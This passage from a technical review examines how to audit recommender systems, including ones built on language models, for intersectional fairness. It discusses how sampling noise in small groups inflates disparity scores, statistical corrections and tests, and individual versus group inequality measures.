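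The bound is loose. An s of 0.1 corresponds to group sizes that typically differ by only about 3.5% from those independence would predict, both overall and within each outcome. With that s and δ = 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments, the extra term is 0.89, which multiplies the permitted ratio by 2.4. Even if no single attribute showed any gap, the bound would allow one group to have more than twice the hit rate of another.

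The guarantee also allows exceptions for a share δ of pairs, which can leave small groups unprotected. With δ = 0.1, groups that together contain 5% of users could fall entirely outside the guarantee. These groups may include many of the smallest, and on a service with a million users they would contain 50,000 people.

The simple sum of single-attribute figures is more useful as an approximation than as part of a bound. The researchers trained a classifier to predict poverty from 1990 US census data on about 2.5 million people. Across 12 sets of eight attributes, the sum was on average reasonably close to the true intersectional figure. The sum failed on synthetic data in which ten two-valued attributes defined 1,024 groups with random outcomes. Each single-attribute average covered 512 groups, so the differences between groups cancelled out and the sum came close to zero.

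They improved the approximation by crossing some of the attributes. Their algorithm starts with all attributes separate and considers crossing any pair for which every combination has data. It crosses the pair that leaves the smallest s, then repeats until no more pairs can be crossed. A recommender service might cross region with language, because the two are strongly related, and leave gender separate. This is a sensible compromise between 69 single-attribute averages and 9,000 group averages, but the evidence for it comes from classification.

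### Audits of language-model recommenders

Recent audits of recommenders built on language models have found mixed evidence on whether real systems behave like the multiplication example or the gerrymandered one. Many of these audits use invented users, whom the researchers describe in the prompt. This avoids the shortage of data, because the researchers can run as many prompts as they like for each combination of attributes.

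*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) found biases for combinations of gender and country even where a language model looked balanced on one attribute alone. The study asked five small open models to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off, varying the friend's pronouns (four sets) and country of origin (25). It ran 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German, with 150 for each combination per language and host country. For Canadians, for example, one model, Latxa, often suggested project management to men and caregiving or cleaning to women. Models further trained to follow instructions showed much less bias.

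The audit compared the suggested jobs with a uniform distribution. It shows which people the models steer towards which work, but it can't show who got worse recommendations, because the friends had no real preferences to satisfy.

*Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested how accurately a model could identify the imagined customer's group from the recommended products. Accuracy was 98% for race, 70% for gender and 95% for the two combined. So the recommendations differ between groups defined by both race and gender, but separate effects of race and gender could explain this without any additional effect at the intersection.

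*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested directly for an interaction between race and gender and found no statistically significant one. Six models played job seekers from four racial groups and two genders and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used subtly exclusionary language, Black personas gave the lowest scores, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Within each racial group, the genders differed by at most 0.16 points. In this case, an analyst who looked only at race would have found the main problem. But the study tested how models rate advertisements, so it doesn't show that race and gender act separately in recommenders generally.

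Audits with real users' histories can measure quality, but small groups are again a problem. Rampisela and colleagues found that measured fairness got worse as they grouped users by one, then two, then three attributes. Hidden intersectional gaps could produce this pattern, but so could noise, since the smallest groups had only one or two users.

One of their measures, the F statistic, helps to separate the two explanations. It compares the differences between group averages with the variation among users within groups, and is around 1 when the groups differ only by chance. For the language model the researchers examined most closely, the F statistic with all three attributes combined was 0.47 for films, 1.04 for jobs and 2.19 for music. So only the music data, by far the largest of the three sets, give good evidence that the groups differ by more than chance. Even there, the differences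 could come from gender, age or region acting separately.

*CFaiRLLM* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT models on films and music, with about 150 users from each data set. The researchers asked for recommendations with and without the user's sex, age or both in the prompt and measured how much the two lists overlapped, in one version counting only items the user liked. They concluded that disparities were typically largest when attributes were combined. With profiles based on each user's top-rated films, the gap in overlap was 0.015 between the sexes, 0.044 across three age groups and 0.094 across the six combinations.

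However, most of the increase seems to come from dividing the users into more groups, not from how the model responds to both attributes. When the prompt mentioned only sex, the gap between the sexes was 0.015, but the gap across the six combinations was already 0.074 for the same recommendations. The 0.094 gap in the film data is the difference between the youngest and oldest female groups, and the reported averages imply that these groups had only seven and eight users, respectively.

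## Why disparity scores mislead when groups are many and small

The 0.094 gap in the CFaiRLLM audit is a disparity score, calculated by subtracting the worst of six group averages from the best. An analyst with thousands of groups needs such a summary because a chart with 9,000 bars is too hard to interpret. But sampling noise inflates all the common disparity scores, especially when the groups are small.

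### The common scores

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) collected five disparity scores from research papers and software and added a sixth, the variance. In the table below, K is the number of groups, Y_k is the measured average of group k, and Ȳ is the unweighted mean of the K averages. The last column gives each score for three groups whose averages are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50.

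| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-worst gap | largest Y_k − smallest Y_k | 0.20 |
| Best-worst ratio | largest Y_k / smallest Y_k | 1.67 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | largest absolute value of Y_k − Ȳ | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute deviation | average absolute value of Y_k − Ȳ | 0.067 |
| Variance | sum of (Y_k − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) | 0.010 |
| Generalised entropy, with α = 2 | sum of [(Y_k/Ȳ)^α − 1] / (K × α × (α − 1)) | 0.021 |

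The first three scores depend only on the most extreme groups, and the other three use all the groups. Generalised entropy comes from research on income inequality, and a higher α makes it more sensitive to groups far above the mean. All six scores give every group the same weight, so a group of one user counts as much as a group of 18,000.

Microsoft's toolkit Fairlearn reports the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups' results. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use generalised entropy. When Lum and colleagues reviewed such toolkits in 2022, most could handle only two groups, and neither Fairlearn nor LiFT gave a margin of error for its scores.

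Some scores designed for recommenders also compare only two groups. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020) uses one from *Beyond Parity* called absolute unfairness, which requires one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. For each item, it takes the size of the prediction error for the average user in each group. It then averages the absolute difference between the two sizes over all items. An analyst could apply the score to every pair of groups, but 9,000 groups make about 40 million pairs.

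Some remedies also assume two groups. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a method that adds the difference between two groups' mean ratings in the training data to one group's predicted ratings. With thousands of small groups, many of those differences would be mostly noise.

### How noise turns into disparity

The effect of noise is easiest to work out for the variance. A group's measured average Y_k is its true average μ_k plus an error. The error is zero on average, and its variance is σ_k², the square of the group's standard error. If each user belongs to only one group, the errors are independent, and the calculation takes four steps:

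1. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, but their squares don't. So Y_k² is μ_k² + σ_k² on average, and the sum of Y_k² over all groups is too large by the sum of σ_k².
2. The mean Ȳ also contains some error. This makes K × Ȳ² too large by the sum of σ_k² divided by K.
3. The sum of squared deviations from the mean equals the sum of Y_k² minus K × Ȳ². It is therefore too large by (K − 1)/K times the sum of σ_k².
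4. Dividing by K − 1 gives the variance:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average of σ_k².

The second term is never negative, so the measured variance overstates the true variance on average. Increasing K does not reduce this overstatement if each group is still small, because the second term is an average over groups.

Lum and colleagues also proved that the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation are too high on average. Both ignore the sign of a deviation, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. For the other scores, they relied on simulations that divided 5,000 people into five to 150 equal-sized groups, with true accuracies spread evenly from a lower bound up to 0.9, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All six scores were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

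The error can be large. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 0.8 for each of 100 groups and is tested on 50 people from each. The standard error of each group's accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.057. Across the 100 groups, the highest measured accuracy will typically be about 0.93 and the lowest about 0.65. The best-worst gap is then about 0.28, although the true gap is zero. The lowest measured accuracy is only 0.70 times the highest, which would fail the 0.80 benchmark for adverse impact.

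The same happens with recommendation quality. Suppose the service with 9,000 groups has 111 users in each, every group has a true average NDCG of 0.23, and the standard deviation across users is 0.33, as found on MovieLens. Each group's measured average then has a standard error of 0.031, and the expected gap between the best and worst groups is roughly 0.24. A perfectly fair service would appear to have a gap larger than its average quality. Unequal group sizes would make this worse, because the smallest groups have the noisiest averages.

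The derivation assumes that each group's measure is right on average, which is true of a plain mean of per-user scores such as NDCG. However, *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) finds that sample size can bias some classification metrics, which can exaggerate or hide disparities.

### Comparing coarse and fine groupings

Analysts often want to know whether a service is less fair by language than by age, or less fair across intersectional groups than by gender alone. They cannot tell by comparing disparity scores directly, because the amount of noise in a score depends on how people are grouped. The next table shows the same 5,000 people grouped in four ways, with a true accuracy of 0.8 for everyone.

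| Groups | People in each | Standard error | Best-worst gap expected by chance | Variance expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.057 | 0.28 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.179 | 0.85 | 0.032 |

An analyst who looked only at these scores would conclude that the classifier becomes much less fair as the groups get finer. Comparing two models on the same groups is more reliable, because the noise is similar for both. But the scores are still too high, and a small difference between the models may be due to chance.

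The variance depends on the average of σ_k², so the number of groups is not a reliable guide to the noise. A grouping with five categories, one of which has three users, can be noisier than one with 40 categories of equal size.

Some of the increase in disparity at finer levels can be real. A broad group's average is a weighted average of its subgroups' averages, so it always lies between those of its worst-off and best-off subgroups. Splitting groups can therefore widen the true best-worst gap but never narrow it. Both this effect and noise may have contributed to Rampisela's finding that disparity scores rose with the number of attributes.

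### Subtracting the noise

Since the average of σ_k² is what inflates the variance, an analyst can estimate it and subtract it:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of the estimated σ_k².

For accuracy or hit rates, the estimate of σ_k² is Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of people in the group. For NDCG, it is the variance of users' scores within the group divided by n_k. William Cochran introduced the correction in 1954, and researchers have long used it to combine results from many medical or social studies. A variance cannot be negative, so Lum and colleagues replace negative corrected values with zero.

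In the example with 100 groups of 50, the measured variance and the correction both average about 0.0032, so the corrected variance is roughly zero. The correction matters less when true differences are large. In another of the paper's simulations, the true accuracies of 100 groups range from 0.1 to 0.9, with a variance of 0.055. Noise adds about 0.004, so the uncorrected variance is only 7% too high.

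With the corrected variance, an analyst can detect disparities among groups too small to test one by one. Suppose the true averages of the 9,000 groups of 111 users have a standard deviation of 0.02, and so a variance of 0.0004. Noise adds about 0.00098, for a total of 0.00138. Because the total comes from 9,000 groups, its margin of error is only about 0.00004. After the correction, the analyst could be confident that the groups differ, and by roughly how much, but would not know which groups are badly served.

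Real groups differ in size. A group of one user has 111 times the sampling variance of a group of 111, yet both have the same weight in the disparity score. A single user's score also doesn't show the spread within the group, and if it is a hit rate of 0 or 1, the formula estimates the noise as zero. Analysts can use the spread across all users instead, but this assumes that quality varies as much within the smallest groups as elsewhere.

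### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

A corrected estimate also needs a margin of error. Analysts often get one from the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples. For a group of 50 people, the computer draws 50 at random from those same people, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does this for every group, calculates the disparity score, and repeats this hundreds of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the scores serves as the margin of error.

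The problem is that resampling adds noise of its own. The original group averages already differ by chance, and each resample scatters them again. Lum and colleagues worked out that a resampled average has a total variance of

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

which is almost twice the original σ². With a true accuracy of 0.8 and 50 people per group, it is 0.0063 instead of 0.0032. Subtracting σ² once from each bootstrap result leaves about 0.003, although the true variance between groups is zero.

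Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the full amount from each bootstrap result, using the resampled average in place of the unknown μ. The same reasoning works for NDCG if the variance of users' scores replaces μ(1 − μ).

To test the method, they simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, either with 50 people in each or with sizes from 10 to 90. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance:

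| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups were equally well served, the uncorrected intervals always indicated a disparity that did not exist. Correcting them once did not help. The double-corrected intervals contained the true disparity close to the intended 95% of the time when performance differed between groups. They were conservative when performance was equal, so they would sometimes miss a small real disparity. This is good evidence that the method works for groups of about 50 users. The simulation had no groups smaller than ten, so it provides little evidence about groups of one or two.

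The correction also changed the conclusions on real data. The researchers trained a classifier on the Adult Income data, 48,842 US census records from 1994, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its results on the test data across five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations of race and age. White people made up 86% of the test data, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and people aged 86 to 95 only 0.1%, or about 15 people. Many of the race-by-age groups in the data contain only one person.

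The largest change was in the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the classifier identified. For both race and age, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero, suggesting a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included it. This example is from classification, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the estimator on recommendation data.

### Testing every group

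An analyst can test each group separately instead of summarising them all in one score. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares such tests with the common practice of flagging any difference above a fixed threshold, here 0.1 in the rate of favourable decisions. It uses two datasets, Adult Income and COMPAS (from a US tool that predicts reoffending), each split at random into training and test data 20 times. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed threshold flagged a difference in about half of the splits, but the test did not find enough evidence of a difference in any of them. For one large Adult Income group, the test detected a difference that the threshold missed because it was less than 0.1.

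Such a test needs larger groups when unfavourable decisions are common. If a classifier refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result counts as evidence of disadvantage. The same minimum would apply to a job recommender if 90% of users got no relevant title in their list.

Testing many groups can also produce more false alarms than real findings. At the 5% level, a test wrongly flags one fair group in 20, or about 50 in 1,000. Suppose 100 of 1,000 groups, each with 111 users, have a true NDCG 0.02 below average. The test would flag about nine of them and about 45 of the 900 fair groups. It would also exaggerate the nine real shortfalls, because it flags a group of this size only if its measured NDCG is at least 0.06 below average.

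The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups, each test then has a false alarm rate of 0.005%, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit is at most 5%. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06. Adding 0.84 for 80% power gives 4.90 instead of 2.80, and the number of users needed rises with the square of that figure:

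(4.90/2.80)² ≈ 3.1.

To detect a shortfall of 0.02, the audit now needs about 6,500 users in each group instead of 2,134. With 9,000 groups, it needs about 7,900 in each, and a million users could fill only 126 groups of that size. Dividing a million users evenly among 9,000 groups puts about 111 in each. With so few users, the smallest shortfall the audit could reliably detect is 0.17, which would make a group's recommendations almost three-quarters worse than average.

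Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction only for independent groups and do not address overlapping ones. The correction also limits the chance of any false alarm when groups overlap, but it is then stricter than necessary. A test of women over 50 and a test of women over 50 in Peru include some of the same people, so they are less likely to produce two separate false alarms.

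*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines testing with a disparity score. For each group, it calculates a confidence interval for the difference between that group and everyone else, and counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If a group measures 0.15 below the rest and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.25 below, the group contributes 0.05 to the score. If the interval includes zero, the group contributes nothing. The score is the average contribution over all groups.

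This "significant excess" is useful for comparing models because it stops noise in tiny groups from dominating the result. The paper demonstrates it on classification data. But it understates disparity when groups are small, whereas the usual scores overstate it. In the example with 9,000 groups whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, almost every interval would include zero, so the significant excess would be close to zero even though the corrected variance clearly shows that the groups differ.

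### Differential fairness and zero counts

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proposes a measure based on the ratio of each outcome's probabilities between every pair of intersectional groups. A system is ε-differentially fair if every such ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, so it is zero when all groups have identical probabilities. A ratio of 0.80, the benchmark for adverse impact, corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

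In the paper's example, a university admits 81 of 87, 234 of 270, 192 of 263 and 55 of 80 applicants from four groups defined by race and gender. The admission rates range from 68.8% to 93.1%, a ratio of 1.35. Rejection rates, which the measure also compares, range from 6.9% to 31.3%, a ratio of 4.53. The larger ratio determines the result, so ε = ln 4.53 = 1.51. The measure is therefore most sensitive to the rarer outcome.

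For gender alone, ε is 0.23, and for race alone it is 0.87. Neither can exceed 1.51, the value for gender and race combined, because a broad group's rate lies between the rates of its subgroups. If ε is small for the finest groups, it is at least as small for every broader grouping. This is an advantage over checking one attribute at a time, because small values for separate attributes don't guarantee a small value for their combinations. The measure also protects small groups as strictly as large ones.

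Because ε depends on the largest ratio between any two groups' hit rates, chance results in one small group can distort it. Suppose a recommender gives at least one relevant item to 40 of the 100 users in group A and to none of the seven users in group B. B's measured hit rate is zero, so the ratio of A's rate to B's is infinite. If B's true hit rate were also 40%, this would happen by chance 2.8% of the time (0.6⁷). Among 1,000 groups of seven with that same true rate, about 28 would have no hits, and any one of them would make ε infinite for the whole service.

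The usual solution is smoothing, which adds a constant α to the count of each outcome before calculating the rates. With two outcomes, the smoothed hit rate is (hits + α)/(users + 2α). The result then depends heavily on α:

| α | Smoothed rate for A | Smoothed rate for B | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.014 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 0.402 | 0.111 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.370 | 0.12 |

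A's hit rate appears to be 29 times B's with α = 0.1, but the same data pass the 0.80 benchmark with α = 10. There is no way to tell from seven users' data which α is right.

Smoothing can reverse the direction of a disparity because it pulls every rate towards 50%. If only 5% of a service's users get a relevant item, a group of seven users, none of whom do, still has a smoothed rate of 11% when α = 1, so the group appears to be served about twice as well as everyone else.

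*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* measured how unstable ε is by estimating it from samples 1% the size of the Adult Income data and comparing the results with estimates from the full data. The unsmoothed estimates were off by 2.1 on average, or a factor of eight in the ratio. Smoothing cut the error to 0.74, or a factor of two. On the COMPAS data, where groups were defined only by race and gender, smoothing cut the error less, from 0.54 to 0.49.

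Islam and colleagues applied differential fairness to a recommender that suggests occupations or college majors. They added up the model's predicted probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no outcomes, which avoids exact zeros, and also used smoothing. However, they compared only men and women, with at least 1,362 users of each gender, and measured whether both got the same suggestions, not whether the suggestions were equally good. Their results therefore don't show whether the measure would work for recommendation quality across thousands of groups.

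### The risk of excusing real harm

A serious objection to these corrections is that they may give companies an excuse to ignore badly served users. Suppose a group of 31 users has a true NDCG of 0.13 when the average is 0.23. A single test at the 5% level would miss this gap about 60% of the time, and with a Bonferroni correction for 9,000 groups, it would almost always miss it. A company could then truthfully report that it found no significant disparity.

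Failing to detect a gap is not evidence that there is none, since a group of seven could get useless recommendations without the test flagging it. Lum and colleagues warn that small measured disparities do not guarantee that a system is fair. In their Adult Income example, the double-corrected intervals are consistent with either no disparity or some disparity in the true positive rate.

Some measures explicitly lower the standard for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, which limits the influence of noisy groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that if the weighted gap can be as large as 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population can be treated in any way without exceeding the limit, because a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. That would leave nearly all of the 9,000 groups unprotected.

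Multiplying a group's gap by its share of the data can also discourage companies from collecting data. A group with 1% of the data and a gap of 0.7 scores 0.007. If the company collects more data from that group and its share rises to 2%, the score doubles to 0.014, although the service is no worse.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that analysts should decide openly who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that a system meets a minimum standard for every group until the data show otherwise. A "pessimist" presumes that it falls short until the data show that every group meets the standard. For a group with a measured accuracy or hit rate m and n members, the highest standard that each would accept is

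optimist: m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

pessimist: m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

If 30% of a group's 111 users get a relevant item, the group meets a standard of up to 37% under the optimistic rule but only up to 23% under the pessimistic rule. The figure for the whole system is the lowest among its groups. The optimistic rule gives companies a reason not to collect data, since a badly served group passes more easily while it is small. The researchers tested for this effect by training models on increasing amounts of data from 18 classification data sets. The figures under both rules tended to rise, probably because more data also improved the models. This is reassuring, but a company that collects data only to audit a system, and not to improve it, still has a reason to collect less.

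Neither rule works well with thousands of groups unless the analyst also corrects for multiple testing, which the researchers mostly don't address. Suppose every user has a 38% chance of a hit, and there are 9,000 groups of 111 users. By chance alone, the lowest-scoring group would have a measured hit rate of about 21%. The optimistic rule would then give a standard of about 27% and the pessimistic rule about 15%, both well below the 38% that every group really gets. Widening the intervals would fix the optimistic figure but push the pessimistic one even lower.

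It therefore makes sense for a recommender audit to report two results separately. The first is the corrected variance, with its interval, which estimates how much quality differs across groups overall. The second is a list of the smallest shortfall the audit could have detected in each group, which shows where it had little chance of finding harm. Groups with too few users to test should count as unknown rather than fair.

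## What equal group averages hide about individual users

An audit could measure every group's average exactly and still miss most of the variation in how well a recommender serves people. In the example with four users, System A gave both groups an average of 0.40, although one user in each group scored 0.7 and the other 0.1.

### Splitting inequality into two parts

The variance of users' scores splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the variance that would remain if every user scored their group's average. The within-group part comes from users' distances from that average. For System B, where the scores were 0.7 and 0.9 in group 1 and 0.4 and 0.6 in group 2, the calculation goes like this:

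1. The overall average is 0.65. The squared distances from it are 0.0025, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and their mean is the total variance, 0.0325.
2. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.5. Both are 0.15 from the overall average, so the between-group part is 0.15² = 0.0225.
3. Every user is 0.1 from their own group's average, so the within-group part is 0.1² = 0.01.
4. The two parts add up to 0.0325.

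| System | Total variance | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, 0.7) | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B (0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, 0.6) | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
| C (0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing B with A would close the gap between the groups but nearly triple the total variance. How much of the variance falls between groups also depends on how the groups are chosen. If A's two low-scoring users were both over 50 and the other two were younger, grouping by age would put all the variance between groups.

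Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, applied the same split to classifiers using generalised entropy, which at α = 2 is the variance divided by twice the squared mean. They proved that crossing a grouping with another attribute never reduces the between-group part. When each person is a separate group, the between-group part equals the total.

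In their tests on the COMPAS data, overall inequality for one classifier reached about 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. They also trained classifiers to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range overall inequality rose too. So closing a group gap can make outcomes more unequal overall on real data, at least in classification.

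### Group and individual fairness in three data sets

Rampisela and colleagues compared the two kinds of fairness in recommendation, using the same measures for both.

| | Films (MovieLens) | Jobs (JobRec) | Music (LFM-1B, from Last.fm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 3,030 films | 19,912 job titles | 51,204 artists |
| Test users | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Attributes | gender, age, working or not | degree, experience, major | gender, age, world region |
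| Intersectional groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Smallest and largest group | 2 and 279 | 1 and 70 | 1 and 4,260 |
| Median group | 31 | 7 | 59 |

The recommenders were four small open language models from 2024: GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt listed up to ten items from the user's history, then up to ten later ones as examples of good recommendations, and asked for ten more. One of the two prompt versions also gave the user's three attributes, so there were eight runs per data set. Adding the attributes usually made little difference. The main exception was Ministral-8B on music, whose average NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208.

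Three of the ten group measures the researchers calculated also work for individuals: the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index. The Gini index is the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen scores, divided by twice the mean. It is zero when all scores are equal and close to one when a few users account for nearly all of the total score. The Atkinson index, another measure from income research, also runs from zero to one. Unlike the Gini index, it splits cleanly into between-group and within-group parts.

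GLM-4-9B, without attributes in the prompt, had these results:

| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NDCG | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.462 |
| Users with at least one hit | 37.7% | 5.4% | 65.8% |
| Gini across groups | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.162 |
| Gini across individuals | 0.705 | 0.956 | 0.462 |

For films, the groups look fairly equal, but individual users look very unequal. Inequality within groups was almost as high as inequality across all individuals, no matter how the researchers grouped users. They report similar results for two conventional collaborative filtering systems.

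These figures are good evidence that group averages hide a wide spread of scores, but weaker evidence that the system treats individuals unfairly. The Gini index is always at least as large as the share of users who score zero. On films that share was 62.3%, which accounts for most of the index of 0.705. If every user had the same 37.7% chance of a hit and every hit scored 1, the index would still be about 0.62, even though the system served everyone equally well in the long run. Much of this random variation cancels out in a group average, but all of it remains in a single user's score. An analyst would need to score several lists for each user to separate bad luck from persistently bad service.

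### Scores that broke down on the job data

Only 11 to 34 of the 523 job seekers (2.1% to 6.5%) got a hit. With so few hits, several measures stopped being informative.

One of them, the average for the worst-served quarter of groups, was zero in all eight runs, so it could not distinguish between the models. Another, generalised cross entropy, ranged from 1,539 to 2,052 on jobs, while GLM-4-9B scored 0.028 on films. The difference comes from the formula, given in Rampisela's thesis, which divides by each group's share of the total quality and replaces a share of zero with a tiny constant. On the job data, each group without a hit therefore adds about 73 to the score, so the measure in effect counts those groups. The eight results imply that between 21 and 28 of the 36 groups had no hits. On films, a single such group adds about 660. Ministral-8B scored 660 there, most likely because neither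 member of the two-person group got a hit.

The standard deviation across individuals can make a useless recommender look fair. Llama-3.1-8B with attributes in the prompt had the lowest average NDCG on jobs, 0.012, and also the lowest standard deviation, 0.090, because nearly all of its scores were zero. The same run was the least fair of the eight by the Gini index, which divides by the mean, at 0.985.

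### Does fairness worsen as attributes are combined?

Rampisela and colleagues found that measured unfairness rose with each added attribute, and they took this as a sign of how important intersections are. But splitting groups and sampling noise can also produce such a rise.

The effect of chance on the between-group share has a simple formula. If group labels were dealt out to N users at random, making K groups, the between-group part would on average be (K − 1)/(N − 1) of the total variance. The F statistic adjusts for this:

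F = [between-group part / (K − 1)] / [within-group part / (N − K)].

Rampisela's thesis gives this formula, which is the ordinary one from analysis of variance, so standard tables show how often chance would produce an F as large as the one measured. The next table combines the published scores for GLM-4-9B without attributes with calculations from the group sizes. (The sizes in the thesis differ slightly from the paper's for jobs and music.)

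| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of group averages | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| Expected from chance alone | about 0.09 | about 0.08 | about 0.15 |
| F statistic | 0.468 | 1.035 | 2.188 |
| Probability of an F this large by chance | about 92% | about 42% | about 0.03% |
| Between-group share of variance | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Share expected by chance | 1.8% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

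For films, the group averages differ less than they typically would by chance if all groups were equally well served. The rise in unfairness from one attribute to all 12 groups is not evidence of a real difference either, because chance alone would raise the standard deviation from about 0.02 to about 0.09. The differences in the job data are not clearly larger than chance would produce.

On music, groups differ by more than chance, but the standard deviation of 0.149 is a poor measure of how much, because noise alone would produce about the same figure. Most of that noise comes from three groups with one user each. The F statistic gives more weight to larger groups, so it can detect the difference.

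The other runs mostly agree. F passes the 5% threshold in all eight music runs and in none of the film runs. In the job runs, it passes only in Llama-3.1-8B's two, where 23 and 11 users got a hit. The probabilities assume roughly bell-shaped scores, so they are least reliable when so few users get a hit.

A small group contributes little to the total variance even when the system serves it very badly, so a low between-group share is no reason to dismiss the music result. In the music service with 200,000 listeners, the 1,000 women over 50 in Peru averaged 0.10, while everyone else averaged about 0.40. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, as on MovieLens, this gap accounts for only about 0.4% of the total variance.

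### Can a measure without groups stand in for one with groups?

Measures of fairness across individuals need no user attributes or choice of groups, and they avoid averaging over very small groups. They would be especially useful if they also indicated how fair a system is to groups. Rampisela and colleagues tested whether they do by ranking the eight runs from most to least fair under each measure. No individual measure consistently gave nearly the same ranking as any group measure.

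They did find that, in every data set, the run rated fairest for groups by the Gini index was also rated fairest for individuals, and the same was true of the Atkinson index. They suggest using the individual version to choose between models when attributes are missing. However, the run with the best Gini score also had the highest average NDCG on films and music, and tied for the highest on jobs. Both indices tend to fall when average quality rises, so an engineer who picked the most accurate model would have made much the same choices.

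Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar link on Twitter in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*. They used voter records to find the gender, race, age and political affiliation of about 174,600 US users who tweeted in every month of 2021. For each day, they measured how unequally likes and retweets were spread across these users, using the Gini index and the top 1%'s share. They then checked whether gaps between demographic groups were larger on the more unequal days.

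Days with more inequality usually also had larger gaps between groups. For groups defined by one attribute, the correlation between inequality and the average gap was as high as 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the two rank the days identically. For pairs of attributes, it reached 0.78. Correlations with the gap between the best and worst groups were weaker, and for political affiliation alone the link was not statistically significant.

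The study measured the attention authors received, not the quality of readers' recommendations. The researchers also did not test whether reducing inequality would shrink the group gaps, so the evidence does not fully support the title. A single viral tweet could produce some of the correlation, because it raises both the top 1%'s share and the average of its author's group. This effect would be larger in smaller groups, which may help explain why pairs of attributes gave higher correlations. The researchers instead suggest that overall inequality may reflect gaps between groups that analysts rarely measure.

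They also show with a six-person example that the link is not guaranteed. Moving some engagement between members of the same group lowers the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.21 but leaves the gap between groups unchanged.

### Envy-freeness

Equal scores may be the wrong goal if some people's tastes are harder to satisfy. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, propose that no user should prefer another user's recommendations to their own. A recommender is envy-free if, for every pair of users m and n,

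value to m of n's recommendations ≤ value to m of m's own recommendations + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The comparison always uses one person's preferences, so nobody has to decide whether a score of 0.5 means the same to two people.

One advantage of the no-envy rule is that giving everyone their best possible list satisfies it, whereas equalising users' scores can make some lists worse. On simulated preferences based on Last.fm data, pushing a recommender towards equal scores cut total value by 10% and left 61% of users envious. On MovieLens, the figures were 5% and 13%. The best possible lists left nobody envious.

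Existing logs cannot reveal envy, because they rarely show how a user would have reacted to someone else's list. The researchers' audit tests this directly:

1. It picks users at random, and for each one it picks other users whose recommendations to compare.
2. It sometimes shows a chosen user what the system would have recommended to one of the others, and records the response.
3. It drops a comparison once the other person's recommendations are clearly no better than the user's own, allowing for ε.
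4. It reports envy if some other person's recommendations are clearly better. If it drops every comparison for every chosen user, it certifies the system.

Throughout the test, it returns to the user's normal recommendations often enough to keep average quality close to its usual level.

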